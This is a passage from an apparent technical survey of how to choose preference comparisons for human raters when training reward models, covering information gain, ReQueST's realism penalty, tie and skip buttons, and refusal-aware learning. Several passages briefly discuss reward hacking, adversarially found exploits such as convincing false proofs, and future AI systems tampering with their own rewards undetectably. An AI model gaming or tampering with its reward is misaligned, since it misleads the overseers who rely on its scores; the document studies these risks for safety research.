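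Identical pairs don't return, because v is zero for them. The close calls that return are pairs whose outputs differ in ways whose relative importance the algorithm is still learning. A careful rater may still give a useful answer to some of them. But late in training, choosing questions by information gain no longer keeps hard ones away from raters as it did at first. This fits the finding that information gain reduced simulated users' mistakes mainly in the early questions.

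Information gain gives credit for learning any parameter, including those that hardly affect what the system does. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose scoring questions by how the learned rewards will be used. For each possible answer, their method takes pairs of reward functions that would remain plausible and measures how well they agree, for instance on the ranking of trajectories. It then picks the question expected to leave the most agreement. If the plausible rewards already lead to the same behaviour, another question adds nothing by this measure, even if their parameters differ.

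This also lets developers ask about one kind of case to learn about another. Ellis and colleagues note that most people find it easier to compare the writing in two paragraphs than in two scientific articles. An algorithm could ask raters about paragraphs, choosing the comparisons that would teach it most about their preferences for articles. They report improvements of up to 85% over information gain in learning rewards that transfer to a new setting, across a synthetic task, a simulated assistive robot and a language task. The approach still needs a formula for how raters answer, and it helps only if people want the same things from articles as from paragraphs.

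### Information gain for language models

A large reward model has too many parameters for an algorithm to track the probability of every possible setting. The usual substitute is an ensemble of separately trained models, such as the three that Christiano and colleagues used. Each model stands in for a hypothesis. The gain is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. For predictions of 10%, 50% and 90%, that is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits. Like the variance, the gain is zero when all the models predict 50%.

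This gives information gain an advantage over plain uncertainty sampling, which keeps choosing pairs that raters can only guess about. After enough random guesses, every model in the ensemble should predict 50% for such pairs, and information gain will stop choosing them. But this uses up labels, and the models will have learned that the outputs are equally good.

In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tried selecting comparisons by information gain to train language reward models and found no benefit over random selection. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. To save computation, they left a 7-billion-parameter language model unchanged and trained an ensemble of adapters, small networks that use that model's internal representation of the text. The pool held about 93,000 comparisons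 between summaries of Reddit posts, which people had already labelled.

Plain information gain again did no better than random selection on Reddit posts, because it chose repetitive comparisons. Developers label language data in large batches, and the algorithm scored every comparison before any answers in the batch came back. If one post produced several uncertain pairs, the algorithm could pick them all, even though an answer to one might have settled the rest. Only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct.

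Melo and colleagues added a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen. With the bonus, the method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same performance on Reddit posts. On news articles, which were off-distribution for the reward model, it needed 68% fewer. The reduction on Reddit was about the same with base models of 70 billion and 140 billion parameters.

However, the bonus does not account for whether anyone can answer. Melo and colleagues warn that it may favour nonsensical prompts if the language model's representations of them are widely scattered, because each one then looks new. They compare this to the "noisy TV" problem in reinforcement learning, where a system rewarded for seeing new things can get stuck in front of a television showing static. They expect better language models to reduce the problem. A better model might identify gibberish, but a genuine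 question in an obscure speciality would still be far from the other prompts, and few raters could judge the answers.

### Pairs that are too alike or too different

A more direct remedy is to change the formula for how raters answer. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) assume that people are unreliable both when two options are nearly identical and when they are too different to have a common basis for comparison. They represent the user's ideal and every option as points in a space, and assume that the user prefers the closer option. They let the noise grow with an option's squared distance from the ideal. Many models of this kind hold the noise constant, which makes widely separated options look easiest to compare.

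If a and b are the squared distances from the user's ideal to options A and B, the chance of choosing A is the logistic function of

(b − a) / (σ√(a² + b²))

where σ sets the amount of noise. Imagine learning someone's favourite room temperature. The current estimate is 20°C, the true favourite is 21°C, and σ is 0.3. Offered 19.9°C or 20.1°C, the person picks the warmer room with a probability of 71%. The probability rises to 97% for 19°C or 21°C, and falls back to 71% for 10°C or 30°C, because both are now uncomfortable.

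Their method, Info-Synth, uses this formula to construct questions without searching a pool:

1. It puts the midpoint of the two options at the current best estimate of the user's ideal, so that either answer is equally likely.
2. It separates the options along the direction in which the estimate is most uncertain.
3. It searches for the separation that makes the user's expected answer most certain. This is a moderate distance, because the formula predicts noisy answers at both extremes.

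When the system can't show a made-up option, Info-Synth looks for a pair in the data. It shortlists pairs close to the ideal question and calculates the information gain only for those.

Nadagouda and colleagues tested Info-Synth on synthetic data, on one randomly chosen person's labels for Reddit summaries, and on a simulated wheeled robot. On the synthetic data, it beat random questions and an earlier synthesis method, although the earlier method wasn't designed for this response formula. On the summaries, choosing from a shortlist was about as accurate as scoring the whole pool and took much less time. For the robot, Info-Synth found controller settings that followed a path more accurately than those found by the other methods. The results support the claim that Info-Synth is fast and efficient, but the experiments didn't test whether people find its questions easier or whether people's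 reliability peaks at a moderate distance.

The formula also differs from the idea behind it because it predicts noisy answers when both options are far from what the user wants, not whenever the options are very different from each other. According to the formula, someone whose favourite temperature is 21°C has a 97% chance of choosing it over 41°C, the same as over 19°C. That seems right for temperatures, but the formula wouldn't flag an excellent soup recipe and a poor explanation of inflation as a strange pair to compare.

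Options that are too alike cause a more serious problem. The formula depends only on the ratio of the distances, so shrinking them all by the same factor leaves the prediction unchanged. If the estimate is 20°C and the true favourite is 20.01°C, the formula gives a 97% chance that the person will choose 20.01°C over 19.99°C, even though nobody could feel that difference. Info-Synth moves the two options closer together as its estimate improves, and the formula keeps predicting confident answers. A fixed threshold for the smallest difference that people can notice would prevent this.

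### Moral choices

Choosing comparisons by information gain is riskier when the rater's preferences are unsettled. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) examines choices such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. One patient might have three elderly dependants and have waited five years, while the other has no dependants, has waited one year and works longer hours.

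In a related study by Boestler and colleagues (2024), participants answered 60 such comparisons on each of ten days, and six comparisons appeared every day. For some of the repeated comparisons, 10 to 18% of answers differed from the participant's majority choice, and answers varied more where participants found the choice difficult. Many participants also weighted the patients' features differently from one day to the next.

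Keswani and colleagues simulated raters with problems like these. For each set-up, they created 50 raters, asked each 5 to 50 questions, and tested the learned preferences on 1,000 new comparisons. They compared choosing questions at random with choosing them by information gain and with choosing pairs close to the decision boundary.

The performance of information gain depended on the kind of noise. When noise was added to the difference between the patients' scores, so that raters wavered mostly over close calls, information gain beat random selection even at high noise levels, while the boundary method lost most of its advantage. When the raters' weights varied from question to question, both methods did about the same as random selection at almost every noise level.

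A likely explanation is that information gain allows for raters wavering over close calls, but varying weights cause a different pattern of error. If the weight a rater gives to dependants changes from moment to moment, the rater's answers are least reliable when the patients differ greatly in number of dependants. An algorithm designed to learn about that weight will pick those pairs.

In another set of simulations, the raters changed their minds once, partway through. With five features, information gain usually recovered and overtook random selection within 10 to 20 more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random selection for the rest of the test, and sometimes did worse. They had been choosing questions to refine a view the rater no longer held.

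The last group of raters followed rules that the learning algorithm couldn't represent. Some used simple decision trees, such as favouring anyone over 50 regardless of exact age, while the algorithm assumed a weighted sum of features. With few features, the active methods did no better than random selection and sometimes did worse, but with many features, information gain had a marginal advantage after 30 questions. Its advantage also shrank as more of the features raters used were missing from the algorithm's data.

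Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring early answers or giving them less weight if preferences are likely to change, and using a more flexible model if features are likely to interact. Unlike random selection, most of these fixes require knowing in advance which problem the raters have. A random sample of questions also remains useful if the model turns out to be wrong, because nobody chose the questions to suit that model.

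## Keeping comparisons close to cases raters recognise

Information gain relies on a formula for how people choose, so it can mistake an unanswerable comparison for an easy one. An algorithm can also check how closely a query resembles realistic cases, on the assumption that people judge familiar things better than strange ones. One way to do this is a likelihood penalty. It needs a generative model, which learns from examples to produce new ones and to estimate how probable each one is. The algorithm picks the query τ with the highest value of

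J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J(τ) is the acquisition function, p(τ) is the query's probability under the generative model, and λ sets the weight given to realism. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so improbable queries score lower.

Suppose a strange query has a usefulness of 5 and a log-probability of −40, while an ordinary one has a usefulness of 3 and a log-probability of −10. With λ = 0, the strange query scores 5 and the ordinary one scores 3. With λ = 0.1, the strange query scores 1 and the ordinary one scores 2. A very high λ makes the algorithm choose the most typical query, even if the answer would teach it little. A moderate λ should be enough to rule out blurred images halfway between the digits 5 and 7, which rarely occur in real handwriting.

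### How ReQueST builds its questions

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, used this penalty in a method called ReQueST. They tried it on handwritten digits, on a navigation task with a goal and a trap, and on a video game called Car Racing. In the last two, the user labels each moment of a made-up behaviour as good, unsafe or neutral. Reddy and colleagues note that the method could use comparisons instead. It works as follows:

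1. The system acts at random, and a generative model learns from the recordings. The probability of a whole sequence is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of each later state, given the state and action before it.
2. Four neural networks learn to predict the user's labels from a few imperfect demonstrations. Together they form the reward model.
3. The program constructs a separate sequence for each of four acquisition functions. They favour disagreement between the networks, high predicted reward, low predicted reward, and distance from anything the user has already labelled. The program starts from a rough sequence and repeatedly adjusts it to raise J(τ) + λ log p(τ).
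4. The user labels the four sequences.
5. The networks retrain on all the labels so far, and the program returns to step 3. This continues until the user is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.

Showing users sequences with high predicted reward checks for reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores without doing what people want. If the reward model gives a high score to a car spinning in circles, the user sees this before anyone trains a system to imitate it. Sequences with low predicted reward provide examples of danger, which are scarce in ordinary recordings.

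Reddy and colleagues suggest that one sign of a finished reward model is that the sequences on which the networks disagree look ambiguous to the user too. By then, the user may be unable to label them.

### How much realism helped

The best value of λ was different for each task. On digits, an intermediate value worked best. The reward model started with examples of 5 to 9 and then had to recognise 0 to 4, so somewhat unusual images were useful.

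On the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues tested only the two extremes. The method worked with no penalty for unrealistic queries and failed when queries had to be fully realistic. They had designed the task to produce this result, as a sanity check. The system started in one corner during training and in the opposite corner, near the trap, during the test. Each query showed a single step from the training corner, so a realistic query could never show the trap.

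Full realism worked best in Car Racing. With this setting, the program chose the car's actions but the generative model predicted what would happen next, so the program couldn't make the car jump across the map. The team had called the sequences incomprehensible even at high values of λ, and they added further restrictions, such as starting each sequence from a real recorded state. They don't explain why the penalty wasn't enough. The search may have found images to which the generative model mistakenly gave a high probability.

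Programs answered the queries in all three tasks, so these results don't measure human confusion. In the navigation and racing tasks, a program labelled the sequences using the true reward. In the digit task, a program matched each image to the most similar labelled ones, so it could name a digit in an image that no person could read. The advantage of realistic queries in Car Racing therefore can't have come from avoiding rater confusion. If people answered the queries, the best λ could well be higher on all three tasks.

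The benefit of made-up behaviour also depended on the test. When the digit and navigation tests matched the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than methods that used labels only for real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. Realism alone was not enough, since sampling sequences at random from the generative model, without regard to usefulness, slowed learning on digits and navigation and produced a much worse driver in Car Racing.

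### The method with human raters

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with paid contractors. The system had to collect apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge or, in another version, touching red blocks. Contractors first spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena to provide examples for the generative model. They then spent 10 person-hours rating generated videos by drawing a curve showing how well the system was doing at each moment.

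The first 500 curves were for videos of random actions. The other 200 were for videos that the program had optimised for the highest or lowest predicted reward. As in Car Racing, the program chose only the actions and the generative model predicted the images.

In the cliff version, this led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, counting the contractors' own falls while exploring. The trained system ate two of the three apples on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning got all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before learning not to.

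So people can label generated behaviour well enough to train a useful system. But Rahtz and colleagues didn't compare values of λ or report how often the contractors couldn't judge a video. Some videos must have been impossible to judge, because apples shimmered in and out of view and long scenes could turn into a jumble of colours. The team says these unrealistic pictures made the feedback worse, even though the behaviour was realistic.

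Contractors were instructed to draw a 0 when a video was too blurry to follow, but a clear view of a blank wall also got a 0. The reward model therefore could not distinguish videos where nothing was happening from videos that were too blurry to judge. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding "can't tell" answers.

ReQueST also needs a working generative model before it can send raters its first query. *UBP2* (2026) removes this requirement by learning as the system acts and people compare its behaviour, without any earlier recordings or pretrained models. However, the system then has to visit bad states to learn about them, which ReQueST was meant to avoid.

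### Familiar to whom?

A likelihood penalty favours whatever is common in the generative model's training data. In Car Racing, that meant random driving, which is not how people or trained systems drive. Three other distributions matter more when choosing a comparison: the cases raters know, the cases the reward model has trained on, and the cases the current policy produces. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions or words, and it changes throughout training.

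Consider a chatbot that helps office workers:

| Output | Do raters know this kind of case? | Has the reward model trained on it? | Does the current policy produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short, correct email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A rambling answer typical of early training | Yes | Yes | No |
| An answer full of flattery, a recent habit | Yes | No | Yes |
| A proof in algebraic topology | No | No | Yes |
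| Code in an invented programming language | No | No | No |

The flattering answer is an excellent choice for a query because raters can judge it, the reward model hasn't learned about it, and the score will affect training immediately. The reward model hasn't learned about the proof either, and its score would also affect training, but an ordinary rater can't label it. A rule that sends raters whatever is off-distribution for the reward model would treat the last three rows alike.

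### Following the policy

Selecting comparisons by disagreement between reward models often works only slightly better than selecting them at random. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) suggest that this is because the selected clips tend to show things the current policy no longer does. In their example, a robot is learning to grasp blocks while its overseer answers a question about not harming people. The answer improves the reward model but doesn't help the robot learn to pick up a block.

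Their remedy is to pick clips at random from the policy's most recent attempts, usually the last ten. They also added extra training on recent experience and cut each labelled clip into several shorter ones. With 100 labels, the combined method scored 803 on average on a simulated two-legged walker, compared with 389 for a standard method that selected clips by disagreement. Training on the true reward gave 949. Gains on other tasks were often smaller, and results varied a lot between runs. Changing only the choice of clips also clearly improved results on the three tasks where the team tested this.

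Hu and colleagues support the idea with an error bound. Let ε be the reward model's average error per step on behaviour that the current policy produces, and let γ be the discount, which sets how much future rewards count. The same error can recur at every later step, so the total is at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

plus whatever error comes from estimating long-term rewards. If γ is 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can grow to 1. Errors on behaviour that the policy never produces don't appear in the bound at all.

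But they matter once the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how a reward model that fits the first policy's outputs as well as possible can fail on a later policy's outputs, even with unlimited data. Suppose raters like longer answers up to about a page and then start to dislike them. If the first policy never writes more than half a page, a simple reward model can fit every label by learning that longer is better. Training then pushes the policy towards three-page answers. A few comparisons involving long answers would reveal the mistake, but another million between short ones wouldn't.

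*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. More labels improve the reward model's fit to its training data, while labels on outputs closer to the policy's own reduce the mismatch between training and use. The analysis doesn't determine how to divide labels between these two aims.

There is also some evidence against always following the policy. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, and found that training on responses sampled from the current model wasn't always effective. Diversity may matter because raters have little to choose between when a policy's answers are nearly identical. The study points to both the diversity and the quality of responses as factors besides distribution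 shift, and suggests that distribution shift may not be the main one.

For systems that learn from a fixed set of recordings, *OPRIDE* (2026) selects the comparisons that should reveal most about the best policy, rather than about the whole reward function or the current policy's behaviour. This resembles Ellis and colleagues' proposal to score questions by how people will use the learned rewards.

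None of this ensures that raters can answer. Hu and colleagues used a program with access to the true reward as their overseer, so it could always judge the walker's recent attempts easily. A human may be unable to choose between two robots lying on the floor in different positions early in training, or between two proofs that are too hard to check late in the training of a policy that writes them.

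### Unusual cases are often the ones that matter

A rater's answers to familiar cases may fit several accounts of what the rater wants. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a train from the people on its current track and kill those on another. Suppose one user wants to minimise deaths and another objects to diverting the train into anyone. If only the other track is empty, both would divert the train. If the current track is empty or has fewer people than the other, both would leave the train alone. Adding more cases like these wouldn't distinguish the two users. A case with five people on the current track and one on the other would, but a likelihood penalty could remove it for being rare.

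Reward models also tend to fail on unusual cases. In the navigation task, the demonstrations led up and to the right towards the goal, and the reward model at first predicted even higher reward further in that direction. ReQueST's high-reward queries therefore appeared in the far corner, past the goal. After the simulated user labelled them neutral, the mistake disappeared. In Car Racing, low-reward queries were the most valuable of the four types, because the car seldom left the road unless the program made it.

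*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for such failures in language models. It trains a second language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. The method keeps a response if the reward models disagree about it significantly more than about ordinary responses. A filter for familiar text would probably discard many of these responses, although they show where a system could earn high scores for bad work.

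Some of these cases are easy to answer despite being strange. If a reward model gives a high score to a page of repeated slogans, any rater can see that a normal answer is better. It may therefore be better to require one familiar output in each pair than to penalise unfamiliarity in both. This wouldn't work for a subtle exploit, such as a false but convincing proof.

Developers can also divide their labels between familiar and uncertain cases. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does this with a setting α. At α = 1, the algorithm compares responses that already look strong, and at α = 0 it picks the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain. Hu and colleagues found that drawing 20% or 50% of queries from the policy's whole history made learning less efficient. That result may not apply to other ways of using labels for coverage, because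 most of that history consists of things the policy used to do. They didn't test queries like ReQueST's high-reward ones, which show what the policy may do next if nobody corrects the reward model.

*SENIOR* (2025) aims for both coverage and easy comparisons. It selects pairs of clips with clearly different motion and encourages the system to explore the kinds of states people have preferred so far. This should keep the questions easy, but favouring those states could also steer the system away from bad states that nobody has labelled yet.

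Another option is to keep the unusual comparison and help the rater with it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider a robot whose user has shown it how to carry coffee but paid little attention to how close the robot came to people. The robot works out which features the demonstrations neglected, picks pairs of trajectories that differ in those features, and tells the user which features to focus on. In simulation, choosing questions this way improved on a standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a study with people, the choice of questions and the explanations each helped significantly, and combining them worked better than either alone.

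The method assumes that people follow the explanation. If a user who should be judging distance picks a trajectory because it avoids the laptop, the robot will learn the wrong thing about distance. Directing people's attention also doesn't give them expertise, so telling a lawyer to concentrate on the seventh line of a topology proof doesn't help the lawyer check it.

### Synthesising a question and finding a real match

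An algorithm can look for a real pair that resembles the ideal one, as Info-Synth does, instead of penalising unrealistic queries. Info-Synth matches the pair as a whole because, as Nadagouda and colleagues point out, replacing each ideal option separately with its nearest real neighbour can ruin the comparison. Suppose the ideal question is whether someone prefers a room at 19°C or 21°C, and the only rooms available are at 16, 19.9, 20.1 and 24°C. Matching each option separately would give 19.9 and 20.1, which are too close to tell apart. Matching the whole pair also ensures that both options are real, but a rater may still not know enough about them to answer.

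### A fluent proof

A language model can assign a high average probability to the words of a text that few raters could judge. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs. Suppose a 500-token proof in standard mathematical prose averages −0.5 per token, and a 20-token message about moving a lunch, full of typos and private jokes, averages −3. The totals are −250 and −60, so a penalty on low totals would favour the lunch message simply because it is short. Dividing by length removes that bias but makes the proof look far more typical, even though almost anyone could choose between two versions of the lunch message and very few people could choose between two proofs.

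Suppose one step of the proof has "less than" where it should have "at most", and the argument fails as a result. If this lowers the probability of one token from 0.6 to 0.3 and doesn't change the others, the log-probability of the whole proof falls by only 0.7. With λ = 0.1, the penalty grows by 0.07. Both proofs are ordinary text under the generative model, and a rater without the training to spot the error may find them equally convincing.

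Training the generative model only on text that raters have read would help a little, because it would make topology look unusual. But people often read things they can't judge, as patients do with medical reports and tenants do with leases. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) analyses a setting in which feedback is systematically biased on some fraction of the cases that a system ordinarily encounters. Those cases need not be unlikely under the generative model.

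Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can recognise unsafe states, which is reasonable for cliffs and red blocks. They warn that this may not hold for future AI systems that tamper with their own rewards in ways no person can recognise. A video of such tampering could look normal.

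## Letting raters decline to answer

A likelihood penalty can check whether outputs look ordinary, but not whether the rater can judge them. Raters may well know when they can't, so one remedy is to let them abstain with a button such as "skip" or "cannot judge". This helps if raters do notice, and if the program keeps abstentions separate from other answers.

### What the buttons mean

When a rater looks at two programs and doesn't pick a winner, the programs may be about equally good, both may crash, or the rater may not be able to read code. A reward model should learn something different in each case.

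| Answer | What the rater is reporting | What it implies about the scores |
|---|---|---|
| "About equal" | I judged both, and they are close | The scores should be close |
| "Neither is valid" or "both bad" | I judged both, and both fail | Both scores should be low, whatever the gap |
| "Skip" or "cannot judge" | I couldn't judge them | Nothing, unless refusals follow a pattern |

Christiano and colleagues used the ties and discarded the refusals, but they had no separate answer for two failures, which raters recorded as ties.

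Other developers remove the tie option. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) did so in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, when they collected comparisons of chatbot responses for NVIDIA. Raters said whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other. Their only other option was "neither response is valid", for pairs so bad that naming a winner would be pointless. The team wanted to discourage raters from avoiding a choice and make them look more closely at small differences.

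There is some evidence for leaving out a tie button. The raters also scored each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and when two responses had the same score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A tie button might have hidden some of those preferences.

Many ties showed up as disagreements between raters. The raters' preferences averaged roughly zero in 22% of the samples, which the team left out of training. If the raters split because the responses were equally good, a tie label would have taught the reward model to score them equally.

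The team also removed outlying answers and dropped tasks on which even the three most similar answers were far apart. This raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.84 on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But removing answers that disagree is bound to raise agreement, whether or not the remaining answers are right.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the same options for a larger dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Under its instructions, raters who consider two responses tied should slightly prefer the shorter one. If raters follow this rule, they all break ties the same way, so averaging their answers won't remove the bias toward shorter responses. The reward model may then learn to favour brevity from people who had no opinion about length. This preference comes from the developer, though it could be a useful correction if raters otherwise favour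 long answers.

In this dataset, a single answer of "neither response is valid" removes the comparison, whatever the other raters said. If each of five raters independently chose that option 5% of the time, 23% of comparisons would be removed. For the earlier dataset, Wang and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of samples had fewer than three usable answers because raters had skipped the sample or called both responses invalid. That figure doesn't show how often raters used either option, because it combines the two and a comparison sent to five people can lose two answers and still have three.

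Some interfaces use the same button for "both answers are bad" and "I cannot judge". Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, asked people with science or engineering degrees to compare answers to reasoning problems, as a check on an automatic scorer. The options were A, B, "tie" and "both bad / cannot judge". Raters called 36.5% of 1,500 pairs ties and put 8.3% in the combined category. The analysis counted responses of either kind as half a win for each side.

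Most of the 8.3% were probably pairs of wrong answers, since the raters could see the reference answer. Raters without it would presumably press the same button more often because they could not judge the pair, and nobody could later tell those pairs from the pairs of wrong answers. If a developer kept the half-wins and trained a reward model on these labels, the model would learn to give equal scores to both answers in pairs that nobody had judged.

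A better form is easy to design. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a chatbot should let a remembered preference guide its answer, two people read 400 situations and ticked every acceptable reply. They could tick none to reject them all, or mark the situation as uncertain. Only five situations ended up as uncertain, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis of replies.

### A formula for "about equal"

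The Bradley-Terry formula has no place for ties. Bıyık and colleagues extend it with a just-noticeable difference δ, the smallest difference in score that a rater can perceive. If g is the score of A minus the score of B, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − g))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + g))

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

The three probabilities add up to 1. When δ is 0, ties have zero probability and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. The table shows the predictions for δ = 1, the value the team used in its simulations.

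| Score gap g | Picks A | "About equal" | Picks B | Picks B if there is no tie option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 27% |
| 3 | 88% | 10% | 2% | 5% |

The simulated raters consistently gave fewer wrong answers when they could say "about equal". This was almost guaranteed because they followed the formula, in which a positive δ lowers the chance of picking the worse option on any given question. The result is therefore weak evidence about people, and the team's study with human participants didn't offer a tie option.

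A more useful simulation compared a learner that used the "about equal" answers with one that discarded them. Using them improved learning on the car, the tossing robot and the Fetch robot, but made very little difference on the abstract linear system. So a tie can provide useful data as well as prevent a wrong answer. In another test, each of 100 simulated users had a different δ, which was not given to the learner. The tie option still helped, though less than when δ was given.

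Allowing ties also partly fixes volume removal, the acquisition function that, without them, scores two copies of the same trajectory as highly as any other question. With δ = 1, the identical pair removes an expected 1 − (0.27² + 0.27² + 0.46²) = 0.64 of the volume. The maximum with three possible answers is 0.67, so a question about two different trajectories can now score higher.

However, the formula treats every "about equal" as evidence of a small gap, even when the rater chose it because they couldn't read the code and had no "skip" button.

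Raters still state some weak preferences when they have a tie button. The ChatGPT users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could answer "about the same", yet only 68% of the preferences they stated were unchanged when they repeated the comparisons.

### What a refusal is worth

Suppose a rater abstains on a comparison with probability a, whatever their preference. Let G be the information gain from an answer.

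1. The refusal itself is uninformative, because every hypothesis about the rater predicted it with the same probability.
2. With probability a, the algorithm therefore gains nothing.
3. With probability 1 − a, it receives an answer worth G on average.

If a rater declines a question with probability a, and an answer would bring an expected gain of G, the expected gain from asking is (1 − a) × G. A question that the rater would decline 40% of the time therefore has 60% of the expected gain it would have if the rater always answered.

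Much less information is lost when raters decline than when they guess. In the household robot example, the robot asks whether its user prefers a fast trajectory that might spill something or a slow one that won't. A fully informed answer provides 0.71 bits of information. The table compares raters who guess when they can't judge the trajectories with raters who decline.

| Chance that the rater can judge | Gain if the rater otherwise guesses (bits) | Gain if the rater otherwise declines (bits) |
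|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The difference arises because a guess makes every answer less trustworthy, including the informed ones, while a refusal doesn't affect the other answers. This difference can also change which question to ask. In the robot example, the alternative was an easy question that would provide 0.19 bits. If only 40% of raters can judge the trajectories, the easy question is better when the rest guess, but the hard one is better when the rest decline. Refusals can still take up raters' time, since someone may spend ten minutes on a proof before pressing "skip".

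The calculation changes when refusals depend on what the rater prefers. Suppose users who want speed decline the robot's question 10% of the time, while users who want care decline it 50% of the time because the video doesn't show whether anything spilled. If the two types are equally common, a refusal raises the probability that the user wants care from 50% to 83%. On average, the robot learns about 0.15 bits from whether the user answers and another 0.47 bits from the answers.

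Discarding the refusals would lose that information and bias the data. Of 100 users who want speed, 90 answer, and of 100 who want care, 50 answer. An informed answer matches the user's priority 95% of the time, so about 88 of the 140 answers (63%) favour the fast trajectory, even though the users are evenly divided. Recruiting more users like these wouldn't correct this bias.

Dropping refusals may be especially likely to bias the results on moral questions. Someone who thinks the number of dependants should have no bearing on who gets a kidney might refuse to choose between two patients who differ only in that respect. If the program drops the refusal, it keeps only the answers of people willing to weigh dependants.

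The treatment of skips in B-Pref, a benchmark for learning from comparisons, has the same difficulty. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built it around simulated teachers that imitate human failings, such as making mistakes or skipping questions. The skip teacher adds up the true reward in each clip and declines if neither total reaches a threshold:

skip if max(R₁, R₂) < δ_skip

With a threshold of 5, the teacher skips two clips worth 3 and 1, although the first is clearly better, and the program discards the comparison. The threshold rises as the system improves, much as a person might become pickier.

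The skip teacher's refusals depend entirely on the reward, so each one reveals that both clips are poor. The Bradley-Terry model can't use that information. The skip teacher reasonably imitates someone who won't rank two failures, but it can always tell which clip is better, so training with it doesn't test how well a method works with raters who can't judge.

### When "I don't know" is better than a wrong answer

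Angluin and colleagues studied mathematically how much it helps a learner to be told "I don't know" instead of being given a possibly wrong answer. The learner tries to identify a hidden rule by asking whether particular cases satisfy it. In one setting, an adversary picks a limited set of cases on which the reply is "I don't know", and all other replies are correct. In the other, replies on the chosen cases can be wrong, and the learner isn't told which ones are.

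Wrong answers are at least as hard for a learner to handle as "I don't know" answers. A learner that can cope with wrong answers can also cope with "I don't know" by replacing each one with an arbitrary yes or no, which produces at most as many errors as there were "I don't know" answers. Whether the reverse holds was unknown when they wrote. They constructed a class of rules for which wrong answers require vastly more questions than "I don't know" answers do, although in both settings the number of questions grew exponentially with the number of affected cases.

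In both settings, the replies are persistent, meaning that the same question always gets the same reply. Repeating a question averages out random errors, but a rater who misunderstands a contract clause today will probably misunderstand it tomorrow, and a hundred identical replies contain no more information than one. Repetition also can't alert the learner to an error, as conflicting replies would.

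When errors are persistent, the learner has to ask related questions and check the answers against each other. If a rater's preference for summary A over summary B seems doubtful, the learner could ask the rater to compare each with summary C. This can expose an error, but it won't help if the rater misjudges all three summaries in the same way.

Refusals can be checked in a similar way. Angluin and colleagues describe a model by Frazier and others in which a teacher can't claim ignorance of anything that follows from its other answers. Under that rule, a rater who prefers A to B and B to C couldn't press "cannot judge" for A and C. Raters might still do so, which would be a reason to recheck their earlier answers.

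Most of this theory relies on two assumptions that don't suit reward models. First, the algorithms usually have a second source of information that examines a complete proposed rule and supplies a case where the rule fails, which no rater can do for a reward model. Second, in the more lenient version of the "I don't know" setting, the finished rule can classify the cases that nobody could answer in any way. That makes sense for a blurry digit between a 5 and a 7, but the score a reward model gives to an unchecked proof can affect how the AI system behaves.

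Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1995) made the second assumption explicit in *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*. Questions near the boundary may receive wrong or "don't care" replies, but the cases the learner must classify never come from that region. They extended one of Baum's algorithms to tolerate such replies. Their guarantee suits handwriting recognition, since people rarely write a shape halfway between two digits, but is less suitable for a chatbot if training pushes it towards outputs that raters find hard to judge.

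### Learning from where people decline

Refusals can be more useful than answers for locating a boundary. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016) show this in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* for labellers who become less accurate and more likely to abstain as a case gets closer to the boundary.

Suppose a developer wants to find the length, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which readers start to prefer shorter summaries. At a distance d from that point, raters answer with probability about d^α, and their answers are right with probability about ½ + ½d^β. The exponents α and β set how quickly raters stop answering and how quickly their answers become unreliable as d shrinks.

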